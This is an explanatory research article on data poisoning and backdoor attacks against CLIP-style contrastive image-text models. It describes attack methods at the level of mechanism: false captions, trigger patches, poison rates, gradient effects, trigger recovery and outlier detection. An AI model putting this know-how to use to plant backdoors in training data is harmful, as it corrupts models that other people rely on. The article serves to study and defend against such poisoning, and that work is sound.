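# Why contrastive image-text training is easy to poison

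## How image-text contrastive training works and what poisoning it means

Contrastive image-text training teaches a computer to connect pictures with words, using images paired with the captions that appeared beside them on web pages. Two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, learn to turn images and captions into vectors, called embeddings, in one shared space, so that an image is close to its own caption and far from other captions. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. In *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained Google's counterpart, ALIGN, with much the same loss on an even larger and messier collection. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sharing Work?*, still describe contrastive training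 on noisy image-text pairs as the dominant way to learn general-purpose visual representations.

An attacker poisons a contrastive image-text model by slipping false image-text pairs into its training data, so that the trained model makes a mistake the attacker chose. Since 2021, researchers have found that very few false pairs can be enough.

### One batch, step by step

Training processes the data in batches of N image-caption pairs. For each batch, the image encoder produces N image embeddings and the text encoder produces N caption embeddings, all with the same number of entries. The training program scales each embedding to length one, so the dot product of two embeddings equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

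The program then computes this cosine similarity between every image and every caption, giving an N-by-N table. The true pairs lie on the diagonal. The other captions in an image's row are in-batch negatives, which count as wrong matches only because they arrived with different images. No person has judged whether any of the captions, including those on the diagonal, match the image.

A softmax turns each row into something like a set of probabilities. It exponentiates the entries and divides each by the row's total, so that they are positive and add up to one. Read along a row, the task is to pick out the caption that really accompanied the image. In the model's announcement, OpenAI's *CLIP*, the choice is among 32,768 captions. The columns pose the reverse task: given a caption, find its image. Written out as Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, give it, though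 with lighter symbols, the contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_j\cdot v_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(u_j\cdot v_k/\tau)}\;-\;\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_k\cdot v_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_j\cdot v_k/\tau)}$$

Here $u_j$ is the embedding of the j-th image, $v_k$ the embedding of the k-th caption, $u_j\cdot v_k$ their cosine similarity, N the number of pairs in the batch and $\tau$ the temperature. The first sum runs over the rows of the table and the second over the columns, which is why people call the loss symmetric. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a true pair, so it shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches one. A model that could not tell captions apart would give each a probability of 1/N and have a loss of log N, about 10.4 for a batch of 32,768. Training adjusts both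 encoders to reduce the loss.

The temperature matters a lot because it sets how strongly the softmax favors the caption with the higher similarity. Suppose a photo has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with a single competitor. At a temperature of 1, the softmax gives the true caption a probability of only 52.5%. At 1/64, the gap of 0.1 grows to 6.4 in the exponent and the true caption gets 99.8%. A temperature of 1/64 is realistic, since Jia and colleagues let their model learn the temperature and it settled at about that value. In a test on captioned photographs, this model ranked the right caption first for 51.7% of images, compared with 39.6% when the temperature was fixed at 1/32. The number of negatives mattered less, since a model with only a quarter of them in its loss still reached 48.7%.

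Jia and colleagues also compare contrastive training with ordinary image classification, and the comparison matters for poisoning. An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of classes and learns one weight vector for each. In contrastive training, the caption acts as a very fine-grained label, and the text encoder computes a weight vector from it. Any sentence can therefore serve as a label, including one nobody has used before.

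Newer models often change the formula. SigLIP and its successor SigLIP 2, which Sun and colleagues build on, drop the softmax and classify each cell of the table separately as a match or a mismatch. But training still treats a pair as a match because its image and text arrived together in the data.

### Why nobody checks the pairs

Labelling images by hand is slow and expensive. ImageNet, the standard labelled collection, took more than 25,000 workers to annotate 14 million images. OpenAI presented CLIP partly as a way around that cost, since the web already holds images with text attached, and trained it on 400 million such pairs. According to Jia and colleagues, OpenAI selected pairs by topic, starting from a list of common visual concepts drawn from English Wikipedia. Selecting by topic doesn't ensure that the captions are true.

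Earlier image-caption collections were heavily cleaned and mostly stopped at around 10 million examples. For ALIGN, Jia and colleagues relaxed most of that cleaning and ended up with 1.8 billion pairs. The filters they kept concern properties such as image size, caption length and whether a caption recurs across many images, and none compares a caption with its picture. Some of the captions are little more than file names.

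The ALIGN paper gives evidence that a larger amount of noisy data can make up for its lower quality. With 3 million pairs each, a model trained on ALIGN's data ranked the right caption first for 8.1% of test images, against 18.9% for one trained on Conceptual Captions, a cleaned collection. With 12 million ALIGN pairs, the figure rose to 23.8%, and uncleaned data costs almost nothing to collect. Accidental errors in such data are scattered, so enough good pairs outweigh them. False pairs that all push the model towards the same error are a different problem, and the comparison did not test for them.

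*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) starts from the premise that scraped pairs reach the learning algorithm without human review, and that any automatic cleaning is designed to remove noise rather than stop an adversary. An outsider could plausibly get material into such a dataset. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites an earlier finding that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the public dataset's some 400 million pairs, by buying expired web domains that it pointed to.

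### Two ways of using the trained model

The trained model produces only embeddings. It has no list of classes, so a user has to turn the embeddings into answers.

One way to use the trained encoders is zero-shot classification, so named because it needs no labelled examples. To sort photos into dogs and cats, the user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", passes both sentences through the text encoder, and assigns each photo to the sentence whose embedding is closer to the photo's embedding. A stock sentence with a gap for the class name is called a prompt template. On ImageNet's thousand classes, CLIP classifies 76.2% of images correctly with this method and ALIGN 76.4%. Users can also combine several templates into one vector per class.

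The other way is the linear probe, in which the user doesn't use the text encoder and instead trains a linear classifier on the image encoder's embeddings of labelled images, keeping the encoder fixed. Accuracy on ImageNet rises to about 85% for both models. The user supplies the labels and may have checked every one, so a false association can reach the classifier only if it is already in the image embeddings.

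### A dog that the model calls a basketball

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines poisoning broadly as an attack on the training stage of a machine-learning system. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. The attacks on CLIP-like models are narrower, and the victim has little reason to notice them because the model still works normally for almost every image.

Suppose an attacker has a particular photo of a dog and wants the model to classify it as "basketball". Basketball is then the target concept. In targeted poisoning, the attacker adds that same photo to the training data several times over, each time with a different caption about basketball. Carlini and Terzis give "A photo of a kid playing with a basketball" as an example of such a caption. In symbols, if $x'$ is the dog photo and C a set of basketball captions, the poisoned pairs are

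$$P = \{(x', c) : c \in C\}$$

If the attack works, the trained model classifies this one photo as "basketball" and still recognises other dogs as dogs. Because the photo is in the training data, the model only has to learn to match it with the wrong text, and need not generalise the error to other images.

A backdoor asks for more. The attacker picks a trigger, for instance the small checkerboard patch that Carlini and Terzis used, and pastes it onto many different photos, which again get basketball captions. With $x_i$ for the various photos and $x_i \oplus t$ for a photo with the trigger t pasted on, the poisoned pairs are

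$$P = \{(x_i \oplus t,\; c) : c \in C\}$$

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tries to teach the model that the patch means basketball, whatever else is in the picture. The attacker can then add the patch to a dog photo that wasn't in the training data, and the model will label it "basketball", though it labels the same photo "dog" without the patch. Because the rule has to work on new images, a backdoor should need more poisoned pairs than targeted poisoning does, and in the experiments it did.

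Two numbers describe an attack, the poison rate and the attack success rate. The poison rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, so 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million make a rate of 0.01%. The attack success rate measures the result, but the literature defines it in two ways. For backdoors, *SoK*, a review of backdoor defences by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), defines it as the share of triggered inputs that activate the backdoor. Targeted poisoning has only one image to test, so Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and measured the fraction that gave the chosen image the chosen label.

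### False captions and true ones

A dog photo with a basketball caption is a dirty-label example because the caption is false, as anyone who looked at the pair would see. In a clean-label attack, the caption fits the image. The attacker might take a picture of a basketball, caption it truthfully, and alter the pixels slightly so that a network's internal representation of it resembles that of the dog photo. This is harder to do, and according to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples.

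Most research on targeted poisoning of ordinary classifiers studies clean-label attacks, in which the attacker does not control the labels. NIST explains that controlling the labels makes the problem too easy, because the attacker can just insert a few false ones. Clean-label attacks are also considered more realistic, because in many systems someone other than the attacker assigns the labels. Abad and colleagues criticise most defence papers for testing only against dirty-label attacks, which they consider outdated.

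When captions are scraped from the web, the crude attack of pairing images with wrong captions is realistic. Whoever posts an image also writes the text beside it, so the attacker supplies both the picture and its "label". The main advantage of a clean label is that it survives inspection, which matters little when nobody inspects the data.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker in this line of research is weak. Carlini and Terzis let the attacker add a small number of image-text pairs to the training data, but not interfere with the training itself or control how the finished model is used. If a user later trains a linear probe, the attacker has no access to the probe's data or algorithm. Yang and colleagues cap the added pairs at 0.05% of the dataset for targeted poisoning and 0.15% for backdoors.

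Papers differ on what the attacker knows. Yang and colleagues assume the attacker knows the architecture and training settings, which is a cautious assumption for designing a defence. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), an attack paper, assumes the attacker knows neither and cannot be sure that the poisoned pairs end up in the dataset. An attacker can put a false caption on a picture without knowing anything about the network, so this difference has limited importance. Some papers consider a much stronger attacker, who trains the model, plants the backdoor directly and publishes the result for others to download. *BadCLIP++* (2026) treats the two cases separately and calls the attacker who can only poison the data more realistic. The success of an attacker who controls the whole training run would also reveal little about why a handful of false captions is enough.

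Published explanations differ on why contrastive image-text training is easy to poison. Carlini and Terzis focus on the data and question whether training on uncurated scrapes is desirable at all. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, a survey (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026), traces the weakness to contrastive learning itself, which works on similarities between embeddings and has no explicit class boundaries. Captions may also contribute, because they are free text and can introduce a concept in countless ways. So may zero-shot classification, which queries the model with sentences much like those the attacker wrote.

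These explanations lead to different predictions. If the lack of checking accounts for everything, an ordinary classifier with equally unchecked labels should be just as easy to poison. If the loss is the cause, a different training objective should weaken the attack even with the same false pairs in the data. How much do the loss, the captions, the readout and the lack of checking each contribute to the ease of attack?

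## How few poisoned pairs have been enough

The lowest published numbers come from Carlini and Terzis, who trained many CLIP models from scratch on poisoned data and counted how often the attack worked. They used two public sets of captioned web images, the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions (CC3M) and a 15-million-pair subset of the photo collection YFCC. The image encoder was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network of modest size. Each model made 30 passes through its dataset in batches of 1,024 pairs.

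### Three pairs in 3 million

For each targeted attack, Carlini and Terzis picked a random image from CC3M's validation set and a random ImageNet class from the 1,000 available. They added between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs to the training data, trained the model, and checked whether it classified the image as the chosen class in a zero-shot test. The attack succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned pairs among CC3M's 3 million, and 20% of the time with 15 among YFCC's 15 million.

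Both cases have a poison rate of 0.0001%, or one pair in a million, which the paper's abstract gives as the share of the data an attacker has to control. At that rate, the attack has a 40% chance of success on one dataset and 20% on the other. An attacker with three pairs would fail more often than not, but a random guess among a thousand classes would match the attacker's choice only 0.1% of the time.

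These percentages are also rough. If each of the 32 models counts as one trial, the standard error on the 40% is about nine percentage points, and the gap between 40% and 20% is less than twice its own standard error. The experiment shows that a handful of pairs often works, but it is too small to establish precisely how often, or whether YFCC is the harder dataset to poison.

The backdoor attack needed more poisoned pairs. With 300 triggered pairs in CC3M, a poison rate of 0.01%, it succeeded 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. The checkerboard trigger measured 16 by 16 pixels on a 224 by 224 image, about half a percent of its area. Neither kind of attack significantly lowered the models' zero-shot accuracy on ordinary images.

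Studying backdoors takes a lot of compute because each model can hold only one. Carlini and Terzis used nearly 10,000 GPU-hours to test three poison rates with 32 models each. For their further experiments they used the backdoor z-score, which needs only eight models per setting. It takes the average cosine similarity of two random images that both carry the trigger patch, subtracts the average for two random images without it, and divides the difference by the normal spread. Unrelated photos typically had a similarity of about 0.1. After 0.01% poisoning, unrelated photos with the patch had a similarity of 0.78, about five standard deviations higher, because the patch outweighed nearly everything else in the image embedding.

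Measured by z-score, a patch of 2 by 2 pixels had no effect with 75 poisoned pairs, while one of 4 by 4 began to work. Placing the patch in the same corner of all 75 training images gave a z-score of 2.5, while placing it at random gave one close to zero. With so few examples, the model seems to learn only a signal that is large enough and always looks the same. Above roughly 300 pairs, random placement gave the stronger backdoor, which Carlini and Terzis had not expected.

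### How often the model meets a poisoned pair

A model that trains for 30 epochs processes each pair 30 times, so three poisoned pairs account for 90 of the run's 90 million presentations. CC3M fills about 2,930 batches per epoch, or 88,000 over the run, so about one batch in a thousand contains a poisoned pair. In the runs where the poisoning succeeded, those 90 presentations were enough to attach the wrong class to the image, and the tens of thousands of batches without a poisoned pair did not undo it.

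For the backdoor, the expected number of poisoned pairs in a batch is the poison rate times the batch size:

$$0.0001 \times 1{,}024 \approx 0.1$$

The model sees the 300 triggered pairs 9,000 times in total during training. About one batch in ten contains a triggered pair, and only about one in 200 contains two or more. A triggered pair is therefore nearly always contrasted with clean pairs alone, and two of the attacker's basketball captions seldom serve as negatives for each other.

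A smaller replication suggests that a similar number of presentations is enough. *ToxicTextCLIP* reports attacks on ResNet-50 models trained on 1 million pairs for 10 epochs, in batches of 512. Each of the 24 target images had 35 false captions, so each image appeared with a false caption 350 times during training. With ordinary captions about the target concept, the attack succeeded for 15 of the 24 images (62.5%) on CC3M data and 16 (66.7%) on YFCC data. Using more than 35 captions per image brought little further gain. With captions that the researchers specially composed, half of the attacks had succeeded by the second epoch, after about 70 presentations per image.

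That is close to the 90 presentations with which Carlini and Terzis reached a 40% success rate. The match may be partly coincidence, since the captions, batch size and learning rate all differed. The number of presentations also can't be the only factor, because the 15 pairs in YFCC were presented 450 times in total, five times as often as the three in CC3M, and the attack succeeded half as often. *ToxicTextCLIP* suggests that YFCC's noisier captions make a false association harder to learn, although its own attack with ordinary captions did slightly better on YFCC.

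The poisoned share of the data seems to matter less than one might expect. In Carlini and Terzis's backdoor experiments, 300 poisoned pairs worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million pairs, though 75 pairs lost some of their effect at 2 million.

### Other triggers and another encoder

The most thorough repeat is by Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. They kept the batch size of 1,024 and the 30 epochs, but tried six kinds of backdoor trigger and added a second image encoder, the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Many links in CC3M had expired by then, so they obtained only 2.3 million of its pairs. A poison rate of 0.01% was therefore about 230 pairs, and 0.1% about 2,300.

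The target concept was always "banana". For each trigger other than the plain patch, they searched coarsely for the lowest poison rate that gave a high success rate. The table gives their results on CC3M.

| Attack | Poison rate | Success, ResNet-50 | Success, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning of one image | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
| Checkerboard patch | 0.01% (ViT: 0.1%) | 100% | 99.8% |
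| Patch, only on images with true "banana" captions | 0.07% | 95.0% | 19.0% |
| Trigger made by an image generator (BLTO) | 0.1% | 98.3% | 13.2% |
| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 0.1% | 83.8% | 12.2% |
| Photo filter ("Nashville") | 0.1% | 78.7% | 41.4% |
| Faint overlay of a Hello Kitty picture | 0.1% | 75.9% | 95.8% |
| Periodic pattern across the image (SIG) | 0.1% | 67.3% | 82.9% |
| Three triggers, one target | 0.1% | 79.5% | 28.5% |
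| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 74.7% | 36.2% |

The 0.01% figure holds for the checkerboard patch on a ResNet-50 and for targeted poisoning. Most other triggers worked less reliably even with ten times as many poisoned pairs. A small patch of sharp black and white squares is probably easy for a convolutional network to pick up, while a slight warp or colour change is spread over the whole picture and resembles variation in ordinary photos.

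On the vision transformer, the patch and targeted poisoning still worked nearly every time, and two of the triggers did better than on the ResNet. But success rates fell below 50% for four of the single-trigger backdoors, and below 20% for three of those, possibly because the transformer had learned less in general. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 15%, compared with about 17% for the ResNet, and it was 6.4% in the BLTO run.

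The 100% success rate for targeted poisoning is based on a single success, since Huang and colleagues chose one image per attack and their reported computing time works out at one trained model per attack. The same attack also succeeded on the other two datasets they tried, RedCaps and CC12M, which is about four times the size of CC3M. In total, it succeeded in four out of four attempts, each at a poisoning rate of 0.01%. On CC3M, that rate meant about 230 false captions for one photo, more than 75 times the three pairs with which Carlini and Terzis reached 40%. The two results are consistent if success rises with the number of poisoned pairs.

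The patch backdoor results are more closely comparable, but their difference is more puzzling. Huang and colleagues reached 100% with 230 pairs, while Carlini and Terzis reached 50% with 300. The training recipes and captions differed. Carlini and Terzis took their backdoor captions from the dataset, whereas Huang and colleagues wrote theirs from prompt templates like those used in the zero-shot test. Huang and colleagues also chose "banana" partly because the word is common in CC3M. Any of these differences could explain the gap, as could chance, since one of the two results comes from a single model. At the same poison rate on the other datasets, the patch reached 100% (CC12M) and 96.9% (RedCaps), so the high figure was not a fluke of one run.

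### Why poisoned samples end up isolated

Huang and colleagues also looked at where the trained model places the triggered images in the shared space. Clean pairs with similar content cluster together, so images of dogs are near each other and near captions about dogs. The triggered images also cluster together, because they all contain the trigger, but their cluster is separate from the clean data.

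To measure this, they took random batches of the training data and computed, for each image embedding q, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch, usually with k = 16. A large distance means a sparse neighbourhood. A related score compares this distance with the same distance for each of the neighbours:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\,\in\,\mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

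Here $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ is the k nearest neighbours of q, and $d_k$ is the distance from a point to its own k-th nearest neighbour. A score near 1 means that the area around q is about as dense as the areas around its neighbours, and a score well above 1 means that q is isolated. On the ResNet-50 with the patch trigger, a randomly chosen poisoned sample had a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one 99.86% of the time.

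Their explanation is that poisoned samples are rare. At a poison rate of 0.01%, if a batch of 1,024 contains one poisoned pair, the chance that the other 1,023 are all clean is

$$0.9999^{1023} \approx 0.90$$

Nine times out of ten, then, the triggered image is the only poisoned sample in its batch. Its 16 nearest neighbours are clean samples that are far away, whereas a clean photo of a dog usually has similar photos and captions nearby. When Huang and colleagues put more poisoned samples in a batch, the distance to the 16th neighbour shrank sharply for the poisoned samples but hardly changed for the clean ones.

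Rarity may not be the only reason the poisoned samples stand out, though. At a poison rate of 5%, a detection batch of 2,048 samples contains about 100 poisoned ones, easily enough for each to have 16 poisoned neighbours, but the score still separated poisoned from clean samples 99.87% of the time. This fell to 63% only at a poison rate of 10%, and raising k, the number of neighbours, to 256 brought it back to nearly 100%. The triggered images thus seem to remain unusual even when a batch contains many of them.

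This isolation helps explain how a backdoored model can still work normally. To classify a triggered image as a banana, the model only has to place it closer to the sentence about bananas than to the other class sentences. It doesn't have to place the image among photos of real bananas or move any clean image. Needing only a few poisoned pairs makes the attack easy, but the small number also makes those pairs stand out in the embeddings, and some defences rely on this.

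### A backdoor that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues then ran their detector on the original CC3M, with no poisoned pairs added, and inspected the images it ranked as most isolated by hand. Some were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", which websites had put in place of missing pictures. The old captions were still attached, so these pairs were mismatched by accident. But the captions described whatever the missing pictures had shown, so they presumably pushed the model to associate the placeholders with many different things.

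Huang and colleagues also found 798 similar images, about 0.03% of the dataset, that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". That is more than twice the number of triggered pairs in Carlini and Terzis's backdoor experiment. Training for 30 epochs would present these images about 24,000 times in total. Huang and colleagues suspected that models trained on this data had learned the cake image as a trigger.

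To test the suspicion, they tried to recover a trigger from the trained model. They blended a pattern $\Delta$ into ordinary images x through a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

$$x' = m\odot\Delta + (1-m)\odot x$$

A search program then started from one of the cake images and adjusted the pattern and the mask for 250 steps to bring the embeddings of the altered images close to that of the cake caption, with penalties to keep the mask small and the pattern smooth. It produced a recognisable cake pattern on two models, one that the researchers had trained on CC3M and a publicly released ResNet-50 that the open-source project OpenCLIP had trained on CC12M. The recovered patterns had success rates of 92.38% and 98.92% when added to ImageNet test images.

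Such a search might find a working pattern for any caption, backdoor or not, so Huang and colleagues repeated it twice with an ordinary class, using the caption "a photo of great white shark". The resulting patterns succeeded on 45.37% and 13.09% of images, far fewer than the cake pattern did. The control is imperfect because these searches started from random values, whereas the cake search started from a picture of what it was looking for. A model without a backdoor might also reasonably answer "cake" if enough cake covers the photo. The evidence makes an accidental backdoor likely but doesn't quite prove it.

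If it is one, it differs from the planted kind in that the captions were apparently true, since the pictures did show birthday cakes. Several hundred near-copies of an image with one fixed sentence seem to have been enough to make the model associate the two so strongly that the pattern overrides whatever else is in a photo. This also means that such an association can get from a web page into a published model without anyone intending it or noticing.

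### How small the tested models are

All of these experiments are smaller than the training runs behind the models people use. The largest dataset is the 15 million YFCC pairs, while OpenAI trained CLIP on about 27 times as many pairs and Google trained ALIGN on 120 times as many. The batches of 1,024 pairs are also smaller than CLIP's 32,768. The resulting models are much weaker too, and Huang and colleagues got only 17% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for CLIP.

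The main reason is the compute required. Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 GPU-hours for each model on CC3M and 600 for each on YFCC. At the same rate, training one ResNet-50 on 400 million pairs would take about 16,000 GPU-hours, and training 32 would take about half a million. Because larger experiments would have taken too much compute, they trained smaller networks to look for a trend. A model with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor. One with 5 million sometimes did, with z-scores from 0.3 to 5.4. At 30 million parameters, the z-score was always between 5.1 and 5.9. Within this range, larger and more accurate models were easier to backdoor. The mixed results on ViT-B/16, a larger network, are a reason for caution in extending the trend beyond about 30 million parameters.

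Work from 2025 and 2026 has done little to close the gap. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) reports 100% attack success on several CLIP encoders up to ViT-L/14, the type of encoder in OpenAI's larger CLIP models. Success stayed at or near 100% as the poison rate fell from 1% to 0.1%. But the poison-rate tests used models adapted to CIFAR-10, a small labelled collection with ten classes, and those models classified about 97% of its clean images correctly. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a backdoor would survive training on hundreds of millions of varied captions.

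In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) still use a ResNet-50 and CC3M. They poison 0.5% of the pairs, 50 times the rate in the original backdoor experiment. That would be 15,000 pairs in the full dataset. Without a defence, their nine attacks succeeded between 18% and 100% of the time, averaging 80%. Their clean model reached 59.7% on ImageNet, far more than Huang and colleagues got from the same kind of network and dataset. This suggests that Chen and colleagues started from an already trained model. If so, their figures describe poisoning during further training of a model that could already recognise most things.

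None of these experiments trains a large model from scratch on hundreds of millions of pairs with only a few false ones among them. How many would be needed at that scale depends on whether the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the data determines success. A few hundred pairs could backdoor a model trained on 400 million if the number matters, but if the share matters, the 0.01% that worked on CC3M would mean 40,000 pairs. The number of epochs also matters, because a model that makes fewer passes over its data trains on each poisoned pair fewer times.

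## What the loss does with a false pair

A false pair is on the diagonal of the batch's similarity table like any other pair, so training makes the embeddings of its image and caption more similar. The derivative of the contrastive loss gives the strength of this effect and shows what happens to the captions that would have been right for the image.

### One pull and many pushes

Take one image, and write $s_k$ for its cosine similarity to caption k and $p_k$ for the probability that the softmax gives that caption. Leaving out the constant 1/2N, the image's row contributes this term to the loss:

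$$\ell = -\log p_{\text{own}} = -\frac{s_{\text{own}}}{\tau} + \log\sum_{j}\exp(s_j/\tau)$$

The first part depends only on the image's own caption, and its derivative is $-1/\tau$. The second part depends on every caption in the batch, and its derivative with respect to $s_k$ is $p_k/\tau$. Adding the two gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_{\text{own}}} = \frac{p_{\text{own}}-1}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_k} = \frac{p_k}{\tau}\quad\text{for every other caption } k$$

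Training moves each similarity against its derivative. It therefore pulls the image towards its own caption with strength $(1-p_{\text{own}})/\tau$ and pushes it away from each other caption $k$ with strength $p_k/\tau$. Because the probabilities add up to one, the pushes together equal the pull in size. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derived the same balance for training on images alone, where the true match is an altered copy of the same image.

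The loss pulls an image toward its paired caption, and the pull is strongest when the model gives the pair a low probability, as it does at first for a false pair. The loss also pushes the image away from the other captions in the batch, mostly from those that currently fit it best, which for a false pair are the true descriptions. It treats the false caption the same way, pulling it toward the paired image and pushing it away from the images that fit it best. The gradient has no term for whether the pair is true. The cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier has a gradient of the same form, so these effects aren't specific to contrastive training.

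### The dog photo in a batch of four

Suppose a batch of four pairs includes the attacker's dog photo with its basketball caption, and the loss uses a temperature of 0.07. The photo has a similarity of 0.10 to the basketball caption, 0.30 to another pair's caption, which is about a dog, and 0.10 and 0.05 to the remaining two captions.

| Caption | Similarity | Probability | Effect on the photo |
|---|---|---|---|
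| Basketball (its own, false) | 0.10 | 5.0% | pull of 13.6 |
| Dog (from another pair) | 0.30 | 87.5% | push of 12.5 |
| Unrelated | 0.10 | 5.0% | push of 0.7 |
| Unrelated | 0.05 | 2.5% | push of 0.4 |

The dog caption, an in-batch negative from an unpoisoned pair, receives 92% of the push. A single training step moves the photo towards basketball and away from its true class, although the attacker supplied nothing about dogs.

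By contrast, in a clean pair that the model has already learned, the image might have a similarity of 0.35 to its own caption and 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05 to the other three. The model then gives the correct caption a probability of 93%, so the pull is only 0.9. In this small batch, one false pair pulls about as hard as 15 well-fitted clean pairs.

*Robust Contrastive Learning against Noisy Views* (Chuang, Hjelm and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a weakness of the standard contrastive loss. The gradient is largest for pairs with low similarity, and mismatched pairs tend to have low similarity, so the loss tends to give them the most weight. But a correct caption for an unusual picture also starts with low similarity, so a training program can't distinguish it from a false caption by similarity alone. The extra weight helps the model learn the correct caption, and Chuang and colleagues accept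 that it speeds up learning when the data are clean.

The batch also contains no correct example to offset a false caption. The original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), describes each training step as a classification problem with 32,768 classes, each defined by a caption and each with one example. If a dog photo is paired with a caption about basketball, that photo is the only example in the caption's class.

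### A thousand captions instead of four

Carlini and Terzis trained with batches of 1,024 pairs rather than four. Suppose a batch of that size again contains one dog caption, at a similarity of 0.30, and that half of the other 1,022 captions are at 0.10 and half at 0.05. Each unrelated caption has a tiny probability, but there are about a thousand of them. The table shows the result at two temperatures, with the batch of four for comparison.

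| | 4 pairs, τ = 0.07 | 1,024 pairs, τ = 0.07 | 1,024 pairs, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull on the dog photo | 13.6 | 14.3 | 100 |
| Pull on a well-fitted clean pair | 0.9 | 13.6 | almost 0 |
| Dog caption's share of the push | 92% | 2% | over 99.99% |

At 0.07, the larger batch removes both effects. The dog caption gets only 2% of the push, and the rest is spread thinly over captions that have nothing to do with the photo. The clean pair now feels nearly as strong a pull as the false one, because even a good match has a probability of only 4.5% against so many competitors. At 0.01, both effects come back in an extreme form. (The pulls are comparable only within a column, since the largest possible pull is $1/\tau$.)

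A simple rule covers the cases in between. If one competing caption leads all the others by $\Delta$ in similarity, and the others are level, it takes at least half of the push when

$$\Delta \gtrsim \tau \log N$$

At a temperature of 0.07, the required lead with 1,024 pairs is 0.49. At a temperature of 0.01, it is 0.07 with 1,024 pairs and 0.10 with 32,768. The dog caption in the example leads by 0.20 or more, which is enough in both cases at the lower temperature but far too little at the higher one.

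At a temperature of 0.07, it would take about 42 dog captions among the 1,023 negatives to account for half of the push. Their combined share depends on their proportion among the negatives, so a larger batch with the same mix of topics leaves it unchanged, though such a batch is more likely to contain a caption that fits the photo unusually closely. Batch size therefore matters less than temperature here.

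CLIP's training passes through both conditions. OpenAI started the temperature at 0.07 and let the model learn it, with a floor of 0.01. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) found that the learned temperature was exactly 0.01 in every CLIP model it examined. Carlini and Terzis used CLIP's settings, so their models probably followed a similar course. If so, the push on a poisoned pair is diffuse early in training and becomes concentrated later.

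Some direct evidence suggests that a temperature of 0.07 is too high for a model to fit its pairs. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) trained an existing CLIP model further, and at 0.07 the loss stayed high for all 3,000 steps. Lowering the temperature reduced the loss until 0.01, below which the loss rose slightly. This is consistent with the table, since at 0.07 a large batch leaves even a good pair with a low probability.

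The calculation changes the temperature but holds the similarities fixed, whereas in real training the similarities change too. In *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023), the gap between matched and mismatched pairs was smaller in a model trained at 0.01 than in one trained at 0.07. A low temperature amplifies small differences, so the loss can be low without large ones. The dog caption's lead would therefore probably be smaller than 0.20. At a batch size of 1,024, the caption would still supply half of the push if its lead shrank to about a third of that, so the conclusion for 0.01 seems fairly safe, though it is less safe at 32,768.

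### How much the push adds to the pull

Even a concentrated push does only part of the work. To see how much, hold the captions fixed and let training move the photo's embedding u. Write $v_b$ for the embedding of the basketball caption and $v_d$ for that of the dog caption. Ignoring the rescaling to length one, a small step moves the photo by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(v_b - \sum_k p_k v_k\Big)$$

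The attacker wants the photo to be closer to basketball than to dog, so what matters is the margin $u\cdot(v_b - v_d)$. If all the push falls on the dog caption, the sum is simply $v_d$, and the step raises the margin in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\tau}(v_b - v_d)\cdot(v_b - v_d) = \frac{2}{\tau}(1 - v_b\cdot v_d)$$

If the push is instead spread over captions that are, on average, no closer to dogs than to basketball, it contributes nothing to the margin, which then changes at half the rate, $(1 - v_b\cdot v_d)/\tau$. At a given temperature, the photo therefore moves from the dog side to the basketball side about twice as fast when a dog caption absorbs the whole push. The pull towards basketball is still enough to move it across without such a caption.

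In-batch negatives therefore strengthen a false association when the batch contains a true description of the image and the temperature is low enough to weight that description well above the other negatives. They have little effect in a large batch at a high temperature, or in a batch with no dog caption. This factor of two alone would not easily explain a threefold or tenfold difference in the number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs, although small advantages can add up over many steps.

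### What a low temperature does to the rest of the space

Wang and Liu measured how temperature affects models trained on images alone. They proved that as the temperature falls, the push becomes steadily more concentrated on the nearest competitors. In the limit, only the nearest competitor is pushed away, and a model trained with that limiting loss learned nothing useful. At the other extreme, where every competitor gets an equal push, a linear probe on 100 ImageNet classes reached 48.1%, compared with 75.1% for a model trained at a temperature of 0.3. Limiting the equal push to the 4,095 nearest competitors raised accuracy to 74.3%.

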